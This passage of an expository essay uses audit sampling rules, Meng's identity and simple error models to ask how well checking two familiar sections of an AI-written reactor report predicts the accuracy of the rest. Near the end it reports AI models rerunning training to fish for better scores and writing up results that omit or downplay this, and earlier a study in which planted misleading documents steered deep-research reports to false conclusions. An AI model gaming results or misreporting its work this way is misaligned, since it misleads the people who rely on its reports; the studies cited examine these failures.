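Financial auditors have a problem similar to the engineer's. They must give an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole but seldom have time to examine every transaction. For companies listed in the United States, the rules on partial checking are in *AS 2315*, an audit sampling standard that dates from 1983. It belongs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit those companies. An auditor who treated two familiar sections as a sample of the whole document would break several of these rules.

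### The rules for audit samples

The standard separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor who can tolerate failures in 5% of items checks 60 and finds none, which makes the sampling risk acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same 5% limit (3/60). Nonsampling risk includes choosing the wrong test and failing to recognise errors. In the PCAOB's view, firms can make it negligible through good planning and supervision. An engineer reading alone has no supervisor and, judging by the DeepFact specialists, may miss more than four in ten errors.

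Auditors worry less about rejecting good accounts than about accepting bad ones, because after a wrong rejection they do more work and usually discover that the accounts were sound. But a reader who wrongly rejects a document usually stops reading, so nothing corrects the mistake.

For a sample to be representative, every item should have a chance of being selected. In the engineer's check, 320 of the 400 claims had no chance. A claim about uranium enrichment could not have been among the 80 checked, however many errors its section contained.

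The engineer could try to follow the rule by drawing 80 claims at random from the whole document. About 64 of them would come from the eight unfamiliar sections, and replacing those with claims from the familiar sections would recreate the original check. Auditors face a similar problem when the paperwork for a selected item is missing. They have to ask what they would conclude if every item they couldn't examine were wrong. If their conclusion would stay the same, they can leave those items untested. If not, they should consider another way to test them. No document would pass with 64 of its 80 sampled claims counted as wrong, so the engineer would need another test, such as asking a colleague who knows about nuclear fuel.

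Auditors project the errors in a sample only to the items from which they drew it. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole. Items that the auditor chose to examine in full are not part of the sample, and the auditor adds their errors to the total without projecting them to other items. The engineer read every claim in the two familiar sections, so under these rules the 80 claims are not a sample. Their six errors add six to the total and don't support a forecast of 24 errors, or any other number, among the other 320 claims.

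Auditors examine in full any item that could matter on its own, such as an invoice big enough to distort the whole account if it were wrong. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms, all of which required or encouraged this. The equivalent in a document is an essential claim, one that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Suppose the case for small reactors depends on what they cost to build, how long they take to license and whether anyone can supply their fuel. The engineer can judge only the cost. If no supplier can make the fuel, the proposal fails even if all 80 familiar claims are true.

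Auditors can also divide the items into fairly uniform groups, sample each group and project each result separately before adding them up. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) applies this method to AI-written claims. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, 89 chosen at random and 11 chosen because a second AI judge had disputed them. Two of the 89 were wrong (2.2%), as were three of the 11 (27.3%). Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 5%. Because disputed claims were rare among the 14,274 that the verifier had accepted, the researchers projected each group separately and estimated an overall rate of 3.2%. In the reactor document, the ten sections are the obvious groups, but the engineer has complete results for only two and so has nothing to project for the other eight.

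A sample of what someone wrote down cannot reveal what they left out. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor starts from payments the company made later and checks whether the earlier accounts included the bills. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents. Similarly, the engineer could check a grid operator's list of planned power stations and storage projects for options that the document never mentions. Because the list comes from outside the document, the AI system's omissions don't affect it.

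Finally, auditors must consider what caused the errors they find, and fraud ordinarily requires them to look at the implications more broadly than a mistake does. This distinction is useful even if an AI system doesn't intend to deceive. A transformer price from an out-of-date table may affect nothing else. A citation to a report that doesn't exist is more worrying, because the system may have invented references in all ten sections. After finding one, the engineer should look up references throughout the document, which takes no knowledge of reactor physics. After one nonexistent book was discovered in Deloitte's Australian report, a review found more errors. An invented source in a familiar section is therefore a good reason to inspect the unfamiliar ones, though it can't be used to estimate how many errors they contain.

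### Haphazard selection

When testing amounts, the standard allows auditors to select items haphazardly instead of using random numbers. This means picking items without any system while trying to avoid conscious bias. A reader who checks whatever catches their eye in a document is doing something similar, usually with less care.

Deming warned in 1954 that haphazard samples might be unrepresentative. Some auditing experts recommended compensating with larger samples, up to twice the usual size. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested that remedy in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, asking 142 people to choose haphazard samples from two simulated populations. According to their summary in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students, and the populations were items in inventory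 bins and a set of vouchers.

The size and location of the items biased the students' choices. Larger samples reduced this bias only slightly in one population and made no statistically significant difference to it in the other. Hall and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to ignore the physical features of items, which the audit guidance requires them to do. Practising auditors might do better than students. A larger sample would not remove the bias, because a person who chooses another 40 items will choose them with the same habits.

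The authors suspected that the same thing would happen when auditors picked entries from a list. Hall, Higson and colleagues (2012), in *Haphazard sampling*, tested this by comparing haphazard choices from lists with random samples. They expected people to save effort, aim for variety and respond to how the entries looked. In *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), a summary of the work, they reported that three experiments confirmed several differences between the two kinds of sample. They warned that haphazard selection may not be a reliable substitute for random selection, and that auditors who kept using it without an effective remedy might face extra legal and regulatory risks.

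Someone checking a document probably has similar habits. A short claim with a number and a link is easier to check than a long sentence about when a licensing exemption applies. Evans chose his smartphone figure partly because it was easy to check. Such preferences distort the estimated error rate only if whatever makes a claim attractive to check also makes it more or less likely to be true. If short claims are wrong as often as long ones, a sample with too many short claims will still give the right rate on average.

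Despite these experiments, the PCAOB still lists haphazard selection alongside random selection as an acceptable way to choose a sample. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues used haphazard selection in tests of amounts. Three of them required a larger sample to compensate for not selecting randomly, but that remedy did little in the 2001 experiment.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council also allows haphazard selection but wants firms to encourage random selection wherever feasible. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* covered seven large firms and found several audits in which the team had recorded its method as "random" when it was haphazard. The FRC accepts that haphazard selection may sometimes be the best method, for instance when auditors pick goods from a warehouse floor to check whether the stock list includes them. A reader with a computer can number the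 claims in a document and select from them at random, so this exception seldom applies.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a non-random sample will be from the truth. The formula in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies to any sample, however someone chose it. For a document, it becomes

$$\text{error rate among checked claims} - \text{true error rate} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

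Here f is the share of claims that the reader checks, and ρ is the correlation, over all 400 claims, between being checked and being false. The correlation is negative if the reader tends to check true claims. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of G, which is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. For a true error rate p, σ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

To derive the formula, let R be 1 for a checked claim and 0 for an unchecked one. The error rate among checked claims is the average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true error rate, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ for R and σ for G. Dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra and requires no assumption about probability.

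Suppose 40 of the 400 claims in the reactor document are false, a true error rate of 10%, which makes σ equal to 0.3. The engineer checks a fifth of the claims, so f is 0.2 and the square root is 2. If the correlation is −0.1, the difference is −0.1 × 2 × 0.3, or −0.06. Even an engineer who never missed an error would then see an error rate of only 4%, or about three errors in 80 claims, while the other 320 claims would contain about 37.

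The table gives the results for other correlations, with the true rate still at 10%. The forecast is what the engineer would expect from applying the familiar sections' error rate to the rest of the document.

| Correlation | Error rate in the 80 familiar claims | Forecast errors in the other 320 | Actual errors in the other 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.167 | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| −0.1 | 4% | 13 | 37 |
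| −0.05 | 7% | 22 | 34 |
| 0 | 10% | 32 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 51 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 70 | 22 |

A correlation of −0.1 would count as weak in most research, but here it is more than halfway to the lowest possible value, −0.167, at which the familiar sections contain no errors.

Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen items that would be as informative as the actual sample. It is approximately

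$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

For the engineer this is 0.25 × 100, so the 80 familiar claims estimate the true rate about as accurately as 25 random ones would. A random sample of 25 would typically miss the true rate by the same six percentage points, though it could miss in either direction.

Even random samples have some correlation by chance, typically about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for a population of N, or 0.05 for 400 claims. The engineer's −0.1 is only twice that, so it does moderate damage. The same correlation would do far more damage in a large population, where chance produces almost none. Meng used surveys from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster so. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate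 only about as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

More checking can make a reader more confident in the wrong answer, an effect Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. With three errors in 80 claims, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%, which just includes the true rate of 10%. If the document had 4,000 claims and the engineer checked 800 of them, the same correlation would again produce an observed rate of 4%, and the 800 claims would still be only as informative as about 25 random ones. But the interval would run from roughly 3% to 5.5%, well below the true rate.

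The engineer cannot correct for the correlation because the sample, which includes only claims the engineer checked, contains no direct information about it. Meng could calculate the correlation for the election only because officials had counted the votes. Pollsters often try to correct a biased sample by weighting each person's answer in inverse proportion to that person's chance of being included. That can't work for claims about nuclear fuel or licensing law, which had no chance of being included.

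Meng's identity also assumes that the recorded values are right, so a checker's own mistakes come on top of the selection bias. If the engineer finds only 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms, the observed rate falls from 4% to 2.4%, about a quarter of the true rate. The selection bias is also worse if the engineer specializes in only one of the two sections, because f falls to 0.1 and the square root rises to 3. The same correlation of −0.1 would then reduce the observed rate from the true 10% to 1%. The engineer would most likely find no errors in that section and think the document was excellent.

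### The direction of the bias

Familiar sections are likely to be more accurate than the rest. AI systems learn from textbooks, manuals, exam questions and internet forum answers, and people in common professions have written a lot of these. For example, many more people have written about how electricity grids work than about how to license a new type of reactor. A reader with a common profession may therefore be checking the sections where the system is most accurate.

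The reader may also have improved the familiar sections without meaning to bias the check. If the engineer commissioned the document, they could give precise instructions about the grid and send back drafts that contained mistakes. They could do much less of this for nuclear fuel. The grid section would then show what the system can do with an expert's help, which the fuel section mostly lacked. This may be the strongest reason for a reader to distrust a check that finds no errors in a document they helped to write.

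Within a familiar section, the claims that are quick to check may also be the ones an AI system gets right. Huang and colleagues found that some claims took hours to check because the evidence was scattered across technical sources. An AI system also has to find and combine those sources, so it probably makes more mistakes on these claims, which a reader in a hurry skips.

But the familiar sections can also be less accurate than the rest. Specialists know many things that are unpublished or behind a paywall, such as what contractors really charge or which substations have no spare capacity. An AI system that can't find such facts may guess. Its section on the general history of nuclear power could be almost perfect while the engineer finds many bad estimates in the section on construction costs. Illingworth's case was extreme because few people other than the authors could have written anything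 about his study.

Readers also tend to check claims that look wrong, which makes the document seem worse than it is. In the cardiology study, claims that the second AI judge had disputed were wrong about 12 times as often as claims chosen at random. Experts may be similarly good at spotting errors, in which case the error rate among the claims they find suspicious will be much higher than the rate in the whole document. For the same reason, DeepFact's figure of 27% is probably too high for whole reports.

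The biases in the two directions could even cancel out for the engineer. Textbooks cover the principles of grid engineering, while the true costs of recent construction projects are often commercial secrets. If the grid section has few errors and the construction section has many, their combined error rate could be close to that of the whole document, but only by luck. Measurements of how AI accuracy varies between subjects can help, although they describe averages over many documents. Without such measurements, the reader has to judge how well documented each subject is and how much they shaped the text. A low error rate is more reassuring in an obscure speciality than in a textbook subject, if the reader can recognise the errors there.

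## How far the accuracy of one section predicts another's

The accuracy of the grid and construction sections is evidence about the fuel and licensing sections only if some of the same things cause errors in all four. This is true even if the engineer has caught every error in the first two and neither subject is unusually easy or hard for the AI system.

Some causes of error affect a whole document. The system may be weak in general or careless with sources, or it may have relied throughout on one misleading report. Other causes affect only one section. If little has been published on licensing a new type of reactor, the system may guess about licensing and be accurate everywhere else. Checking the grid section can reveal that the system is careless, but not that it guessed about licensing.

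### Causes that sections share

A single misleading source can lead a report to a false conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research tasks, chose a false conclusion for each, and generated documents that supported it. They then added these documents to the material that deep research systems could find. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added. The document's position in the search results made little difference, and adding more documents did not consistently raise the rate. Five AI models had each identified every document as misleading when they checked it on its own, so the deep research systems were failing to apply a check that similar models could do.

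In the reactor document, a false construction cost from such a source might appear in the sections on finance, electricity prices and rival technologies. Zhu and colleagues scored whole reports, so their figures don't show how many sections a bad source typically affects. But Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* that deep research systems often rely on a few sources and reuse them across sections in slightly different words. Outright repetition was modest in the four commercial systems they tested, which averaged between 3.15 and 3.71 on a scale where 4 means that two paragraphs don't overlap at all.

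Sections can also share a source without citing it twice. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a checker that traces uncited claims back to earlier citations. In their example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of new solar cells and says in the next paragraph that solar farms will need less land. The second claim has no citation of its own and relies on the source cited for the first. An error in the efficiency figure would undermine both claims.

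Most invented references don't seem to spread this way, at least in conversations. *HalluHard* (2026) counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of a conversation came up again later. The count was 16 of 299 (5%) for GPT-5 and 34 of 166 (20%) for the newer GPT-5.2.

A system can also make the same kind of error across subjects. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how AI systems described earlier papers on a research question. In the harder sets of questions, the systems made 138 false claims that a paper closely matched the question. In 135 of these, they exaggerated the closeness of papers that all had the same grade of relevance. As with an invented reference, an engineer who finds this kind of exaggeration in the grid section should look for it in the other eight.

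### A model of documents and sections

A simple statistical model shows how much the balance between shared and local causes matters. It treats a section's underlying error rate as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{section error rate} = \text{overall mean} + \text{document effect} + \text{section effect}$$

The overall mean is the average rate for documents of this kind from this system. The document effect raises or lowers the rate in every section of one document, and the section effect changes it in only one section. Let D be the variance of the document effects and S the variance of the section effects, and assume the effects are independent.

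The engineer checks k sections, finds some average error rate in them, and wants to predict the rate in a section they can't judge. The best straight-line prediction is

$$\text{prediction} = \text{mean} + b \times (\text{observed rate} - \text{mean}), \qquad b = \frac{D}{D + S/k + v/k}$$

The slope b is the covariance between the observed rate and the unknown one, divided by the variance of the observed rate. Two sections of a document share only the document effect, so the covariance is D. The observed rate varies for three reasons: the document effect (D), the average of k section effects (S/k), and luck in the individual claims (v/k). Luck matters even though the engineer reads every claim, because a section of 40 claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, won't always contain exactly four false ones. The variance from luck in one section, v, is 0.1 × 0.9 / 40, or 0.00225.

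Suppose the mean is 10%, document effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and section effects have one of 6 points. The engineer finds no errors in two sections of 40 claims. Then

$$b = \frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.06^2/2 + 0.00225/2} \approx 0.235$$

and the predicted error rate elsewhere is 10% − 0.235 × 10%, or 7.6%. Two spotless sections have lowered the engineer's forecast for the other 320 claims from 32 errors to about 24. If the two standard deviations are the other way round, the slope is about 0.70, the predicted rate is 3.0%, and the forecast falls to about ten errors.

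The total variation between sections is the same throughout the table, and only the share of it common to the whole document changes. The last column uses the six errors the engineer found in 80 claims at the start.

| Document standard deviation | Section standard deviation | Slope | Predicted rate elsewhere after no errors | After six errors in 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.7 points | 0 | 10% | 10% |
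| 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.70 | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| 6.7 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.0% | 8.0% |

The top row repeats Mood's result that, with no shared variation, a check reveals nothing about the rest of the document. By the same arithmetic, a reader who finds many errors should expect a lower error rate elsewhere. If 16 of the 80 familiar claims were false, the predicted rate elsewhere would be 12.4% in the second row and 17.0% in the fourth, both below the 20% the engineer would have seen.

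Checking more claims in the same two sections wouldn't help much, because it reduces v but doesn't change S/k. With the second row's figures, even an unlimited number of claims from two sections would lower the prediction no further than 6.7%. Ten clean claims from each of eight sections, still 80 in all, would lower it to 6.4%.

These predictions are averages, and a single section can be far from them. In the second row, the true rate in any one unfamiliar section would typically differ from the prediction by 6.5 points, so a licensing section with 14% errors would be no great surprise. (The model is crude at the bottom end, since nothing in it stops a rate from falling below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) avoids this in a similar model of AI test scores by drawing each task's accuracy from a distribution that stays between 0 and 1.)

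### What the reader already knows about the system

The size of the document effect depends on what the reader knows beforehand. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, had four deep research systems from 2025 write investment reports on large American companies. An AI judge then checked whether the cited sources supported the claims:

| System | All claims supported | Numeric claims | Descriptive claims |
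|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 50.2% | 61.9% |

A reader who didn't know which system wrote one of these reports could learn a lot about the rest of it by checking part. The four systems' rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If section effects had a standard deviation of 6 points, the slope for two sections of 40 claims would be about 0.76. But a reader who knows that Grok wrote the report can start from Grok's average. D then includes only the differences among Grok's reports, which are probably a good deal smaller than those between systems.

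*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between two AI coding tools, which had to rebuild 51 published papers from a short overview and the original figures, tables and references. Claude Code's versions contradicted the original more than ten times per paper on average, and Codex's about three times. So the engineer may learn more about an argument's accuracy from the name of the system that wrote it than from several hours of checking, as long as someone has recently measured that system on similar work.

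The mean also has to come from a check as strict as the engineer's own. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An engineer who compared their own strict reading with a lenient benchmark's average would conclude that the document was unusually bad.

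### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans proposes a theory of why the same AI system can be good at one question and bad at the next, a pattern the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called jagged intelligence. Gans compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are questions it has the right answer to, and the planks between them are questions where it has to interpolate. The longer the span, the more the planks sag.

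Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If they need spans under 6 metres to be safe, an engineer relying on the 5-metre average would wrongly conclude that they are safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a long span than in a short one because long spans take up more room.

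In the full model, questions lie along a line and the correct answer wanders randomly from one to the next, so that nearby questions have similar answers. The pylons fall at random with an average density of λ per unit of length. For a question x between pylons at a and b, the uncertainty of the system's best guess is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The uncertainty is zero at either pylon and greatest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length L is L/6. A randomly chosen question falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, so users face an average uncertainty of 1/(3λ). This is twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average length of all gaps, 1/λ.

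A bigger model is like a bridge with more pylons. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes the bridge safer everywhere, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. A user who could see the pylons would do much better, because they could rely on the system over the short spans and do their own work over the long ones.

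The engineer can see the pylons under only two of the ten sections. In Gans's model, separate stretches of the bridge are independent once the density of pylons is known. Strong support under the grid section is therefore evidence that the nuclear fuel section is sound only because it suggests a high density overall. This density corresponds to the document effect. Gans mentions that real coverage probably varies from region to region, with some regions staying hard even for very large models, which would weaken the connection further.

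His paper contains no measurements, and he chose the wandering line because it makes the mathematics tractable. The doubling also depends on questions being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about well-documented subjects, more of their questions will fall near pylons, and the system will seem better to them than it is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's reliability can vary between very similar questions. The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they could solve every family when given several tries. But they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The researchers built the families from questions that at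 least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Errors of this kind would depend on the task rather than the subject. If the system misreads charts, the engineer should expect errors wherever the document takes a number from a chart, however accurate the sections that rely on text are.

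### Differences between subjects and kinds of claim

Measured differences between broad subjects are often smaller than the jagged picture suggests. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 AI answers in Arabic, found errors in 49.7% of answers on Islamic knowledge, 47.5% on geography, 46.4% on science and 35.3% on history. The standard deviation is about 5.6 points around an average of 44.7%, which is much smaller relative to the average than the 6 points around 10% in the worked example.

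Accuracy seems to vary more between narrower topics. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) analysed 400 real conversations with 25 models and found an error rate of 60% for both mathematical problems and questions about dates, and 42% for the next worst topic. With so few conversations per topic, some of that spread must be chance. *HalluHard* found fewer errors in Python than in the other programming languages it tested, and suggested that models make more mistakes in niche subjects. Most sections of a long report are closer in scope to these topics than to "science" or "geography".

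In Haque and colleagues' table, all four systems did worse on numbers than on descriptions, by between 4.5 points (OpenAI's) and 15 points (Perplexity's). A construction section full of prices might therefore have more errors than a section on licensing procedure, even if the system were equally good at both subjects.

A section's position may also affect its accuracy. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors are more common towards the end of long summaries. The models tested were small, such as GPT-4o mini, and a newer system that researches and writes each section separately may not have this weakness. If it does, a reader whose familiar sections come first will overestimate the accuracy of the later ones.

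Systems can also have different strong subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the rankings of MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects. For one pair, the researchers would have needed 432 questions to tell which model was better if the questions had been independent. Because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects, the number rose to 13,621. They calculated this with the design effect, a formula that survey statisticians use when a sample comes in clusters:

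$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times r$$

Here m is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between items in the same cluster. In the worked example, section effects with a standard deviation of 6 points give claims in the same section a correlation of only 0.04. With 40 claims per section, the design effect is still about 2.6, so the engineer's 80 claims give about as much information as 31 claims scattered across many sections.

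### Errors within the same document

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between the error rates of different sections of the same AI-written document, which is the number the engineer needs. The data for calculating it exist. For example, *Nomad* (2026) calculates a factuality score for each section of a report before combining the scores.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check each section of GPT-4's summaries of 100 hospital visits. The faults varied by section. Omissions were most common in the physical examination section (20% of summaries), while invented details were most common in the care plan and in a section for other events. Only 1% of summaries had an inaccuracy in the medical history. *Implementation of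 an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* found similar unevenness at a Japanese hospital, where 9 of the 19 errors of this kind in AI-drafted summaries were in the part on physical function.

The emergency department figures also allow a rough test of whether faults tended to occur in the same summaries. Inaccuracies affected 10% of GPT-4's summaries, inventions 42% and omissions 47%. If these faults had occurred independently, about 28% of the summaries would have had none of them (0.90 × 0.58 × 0.53). The real figure was 33%, which hints that the faults clustered slightly, but the difference could easily be chance in a sample of 100. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the expected figure was 12% and the doctors found 10%. These comparisons are between kinds of fault, not sections, and both models are several years old.

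Two other studies counted errors per document. Errors clustered in a few documents in one study and were spread roughly at random in the other. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), three AI tools answered questions about a set of supplied documents. Gemini made about 16 errors in ten answers. If those errors had been spread at random, about two answers would have had none, but six had none and the other four averaged four each. One misunderstanding at the start of an answer could produce that pattern. In *DealsFlow* (2026), reviewers made 29 corrections to 20 AI-written reports on possible investments. If the corrections had been spread at random, four or five reports would have needed none, and six needed none. One system wrote all 20 reports to the same plan, which is closer to the engineer's situation than a set of short answers to different questions.

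*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, measured a similar kind of correlation. Between working sessions in the same code repository, it found correlations of 0.155 for what it calls divergence and 0.082 for omission. The equivalent figure, with luck in the individual claims included, is 0.13 for the second row of the table and 0.53 for the fourth. If the sections of a report resemble one another as weakly as those sessions did, two clean sections would lower a forecast of 10% only to between 7.3% and 8.5%.

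Sessions in a repository are only loosely comparable to sections of a report, which one system usually writes in one go from the same sources, so the true correlation between sections could well be higher. But for a system whose average is already known, none of these studies gives much support to the 3.0% forecast. The engineer who finds no errors in two sections should probably expect the other eight to be only slightly better than that system's usual work.

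## From the share of true claims to the soundness of the conclusion

Suppose the engineer learned that only eight of the 400 claims in the reactor document, or 2%, were false. That would be a very good result for a long AI-written report, but it wouldn't settle whether the government should build the reactors. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and an error rate doesn't measure whether the conclusion follows. It also gives every false claim the same weight. A mistake about fuel supply could defeat the proposal, while a wrong date in the history of nuclear power may not matter.

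### Chained and independent support

The damage from a few errors depends on how the claims fit together. Here are two ways the document could use 30 claims to support its conclusion:

```
Chained (the proposal needs every link)

cost (10 claims) → licence (10 claims) → fuel (10 claims) → build the reactors

Independent (any one reason would be enough)

replaces coal plants (10 claims)   → build the reactors
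supplies factory heat (10 claims)  → build the reactors
reduces gas imports (10 claims)    → build the reactors
```

In the chain, the reactors have to be affordable, the regulator has to license them in time, and someone has to supply the fuel. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are true is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

In the second structure, each reason needs only its own ten claims, which are all true with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. The argument fails only if all three reasons fail, so its chance of surviving is

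$$1 - (1 - 0.98^{10})^3 \approx 0.994$$

| Error rate | All 30 links of the chain hold | At least one of three reasons holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 55% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 21% | 94% |
| 10% | 4% | 72% |

The chain has a 95% chance of holding only if the error rate is about 0.17%, which is less than one false claim in the whole document. To show that by the rule of three, the engineer would have to check about 1,750 random claims from the same system, more than four documents of this length, and find no errors.

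Most policy arguments mix the two structures. The reasons for wanting reactors are often independent, but the conditions for building them form a chain. If the document had both sets of 30 claims, with a 2% error rate, the argument would hold about 54% of the time. A fourth reason for wanting reactors would add less than half a percentage point, because more benefits can't make up for a lack of fuel.

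The assumption that errors are independent matters too. Suppose half of such documents have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chain now holds 65% of the time, because the errors fall in fewer documents. The argument from three independent reasons holds slightly less often than before, at 98.1%. A shared premise lowers that further. If all three reasons rely on one construction cost that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the argument can't be more than 90% reliable, however many reasons the document lists.

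These figures slightly understate how reliable the argument is, since they are based on the assumption that any false claim makes it fail. A transformer price that is 3% too low is false, but the decision probably doesn't depend on that error. A failed argument can also have a true conclusion. The government might be right to build the reactors for reasons that the document never gives.

### A single fatal flaw

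Suppose that the document has just one false essential claim, which is equally likely to be in any of the ten sections. A perfect check of the engineer's two sections would have a 20% chance of finding it. At a detection rate of 60%, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Perfecting the check of those two sections would therefore raise the chance by only eight percentage points, while checking all ten sections at the same 60% detection rate would raise it by 48.

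A clean check should barely change the engineer's opinion about whether such a flaw exists. If the engineer initially put the chance at 50%, a perfect check that found nothing would lower it to 44%, and one with a 60% detection rate would lower it only to 47%.

More flaws would make it easier to find at least one. But if the document had three fatal flaws, each placed at random, a reader who checked a fifth of it and caught 60% of the flaws there would still miss all three 68% of the time.

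The check is more useful when the conclusion depends more on the familiar sections. If the flaw is equally likely to concern cost, licensing or fuel, and the engineer can judge every claim about cost, a perfect check would miss the flaw 67% of the time instead of 80%. So it helps to identify the essential claims before checking any, and then to examine those in full, as auditors do with large invoices.

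Mathematics has clear examples of fatal flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that three of them were later retracted because of a sign error. Someone could have read most of any of those three without finding a reason to doubt its theorem.

### Faults that belong to no section

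Some arguments fail even though every claim in them is true, for example because a term changes meaning between sections. In the licensing section, "the reactor has approval" might mean that the regulator has accepted its design. In the construction section, "building can start once a reactor has approval" might refer to permission to build on a particular site. Both claims could be correct, but a reader who combines them would wrongly conclude that building can start now.

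Ten sections make 45 pairs. The engineer is an expert on both sections in only one of those pairs, on one section in 16, and on neither in 28. If two sections clash, there is a 62% chance that both are unfamiliar. (The engineer may still notice, because comparing two definitions often takes less expertise than checking a fact.)

The conclusion can also be stronger than its support. All ten sections might show that reactors would be affordable if costs fell as builders gained experience, while the summary recommends building them without mentioning that condition. An engineer who checked the cost section would find the condition there and could mark every claim correct.

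Omissions can also make true claims misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, describes some good examples. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

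The write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which let chance produce a higher score. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. While working, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

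Both write-ups also explained their methods in detail, even though the methods did little, and both barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but that they failed to mention that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A reader checking the sentences one at a time might have accepted nearly all of them. The researchers could see what was missing because they had the models' working records, which readers of a finished report usually don't have.

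The problem may be common in AI-written research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a review found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and treats this as evidence that checking only the final manuscript has limits.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Computer scientists have found a way to keep a single flaw in a mathematical proof from going unnoticed. Ordinary proofs have the same weakness as the reactor document. As the review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains, a proof of a false statement can contain just one subtle error, like the well-known "proofs" that 1 = 2. A reviewer who strongly suspects an error still has to find it. If one of n steps is wrong, checking a single random step finds the error with probability 1/n.

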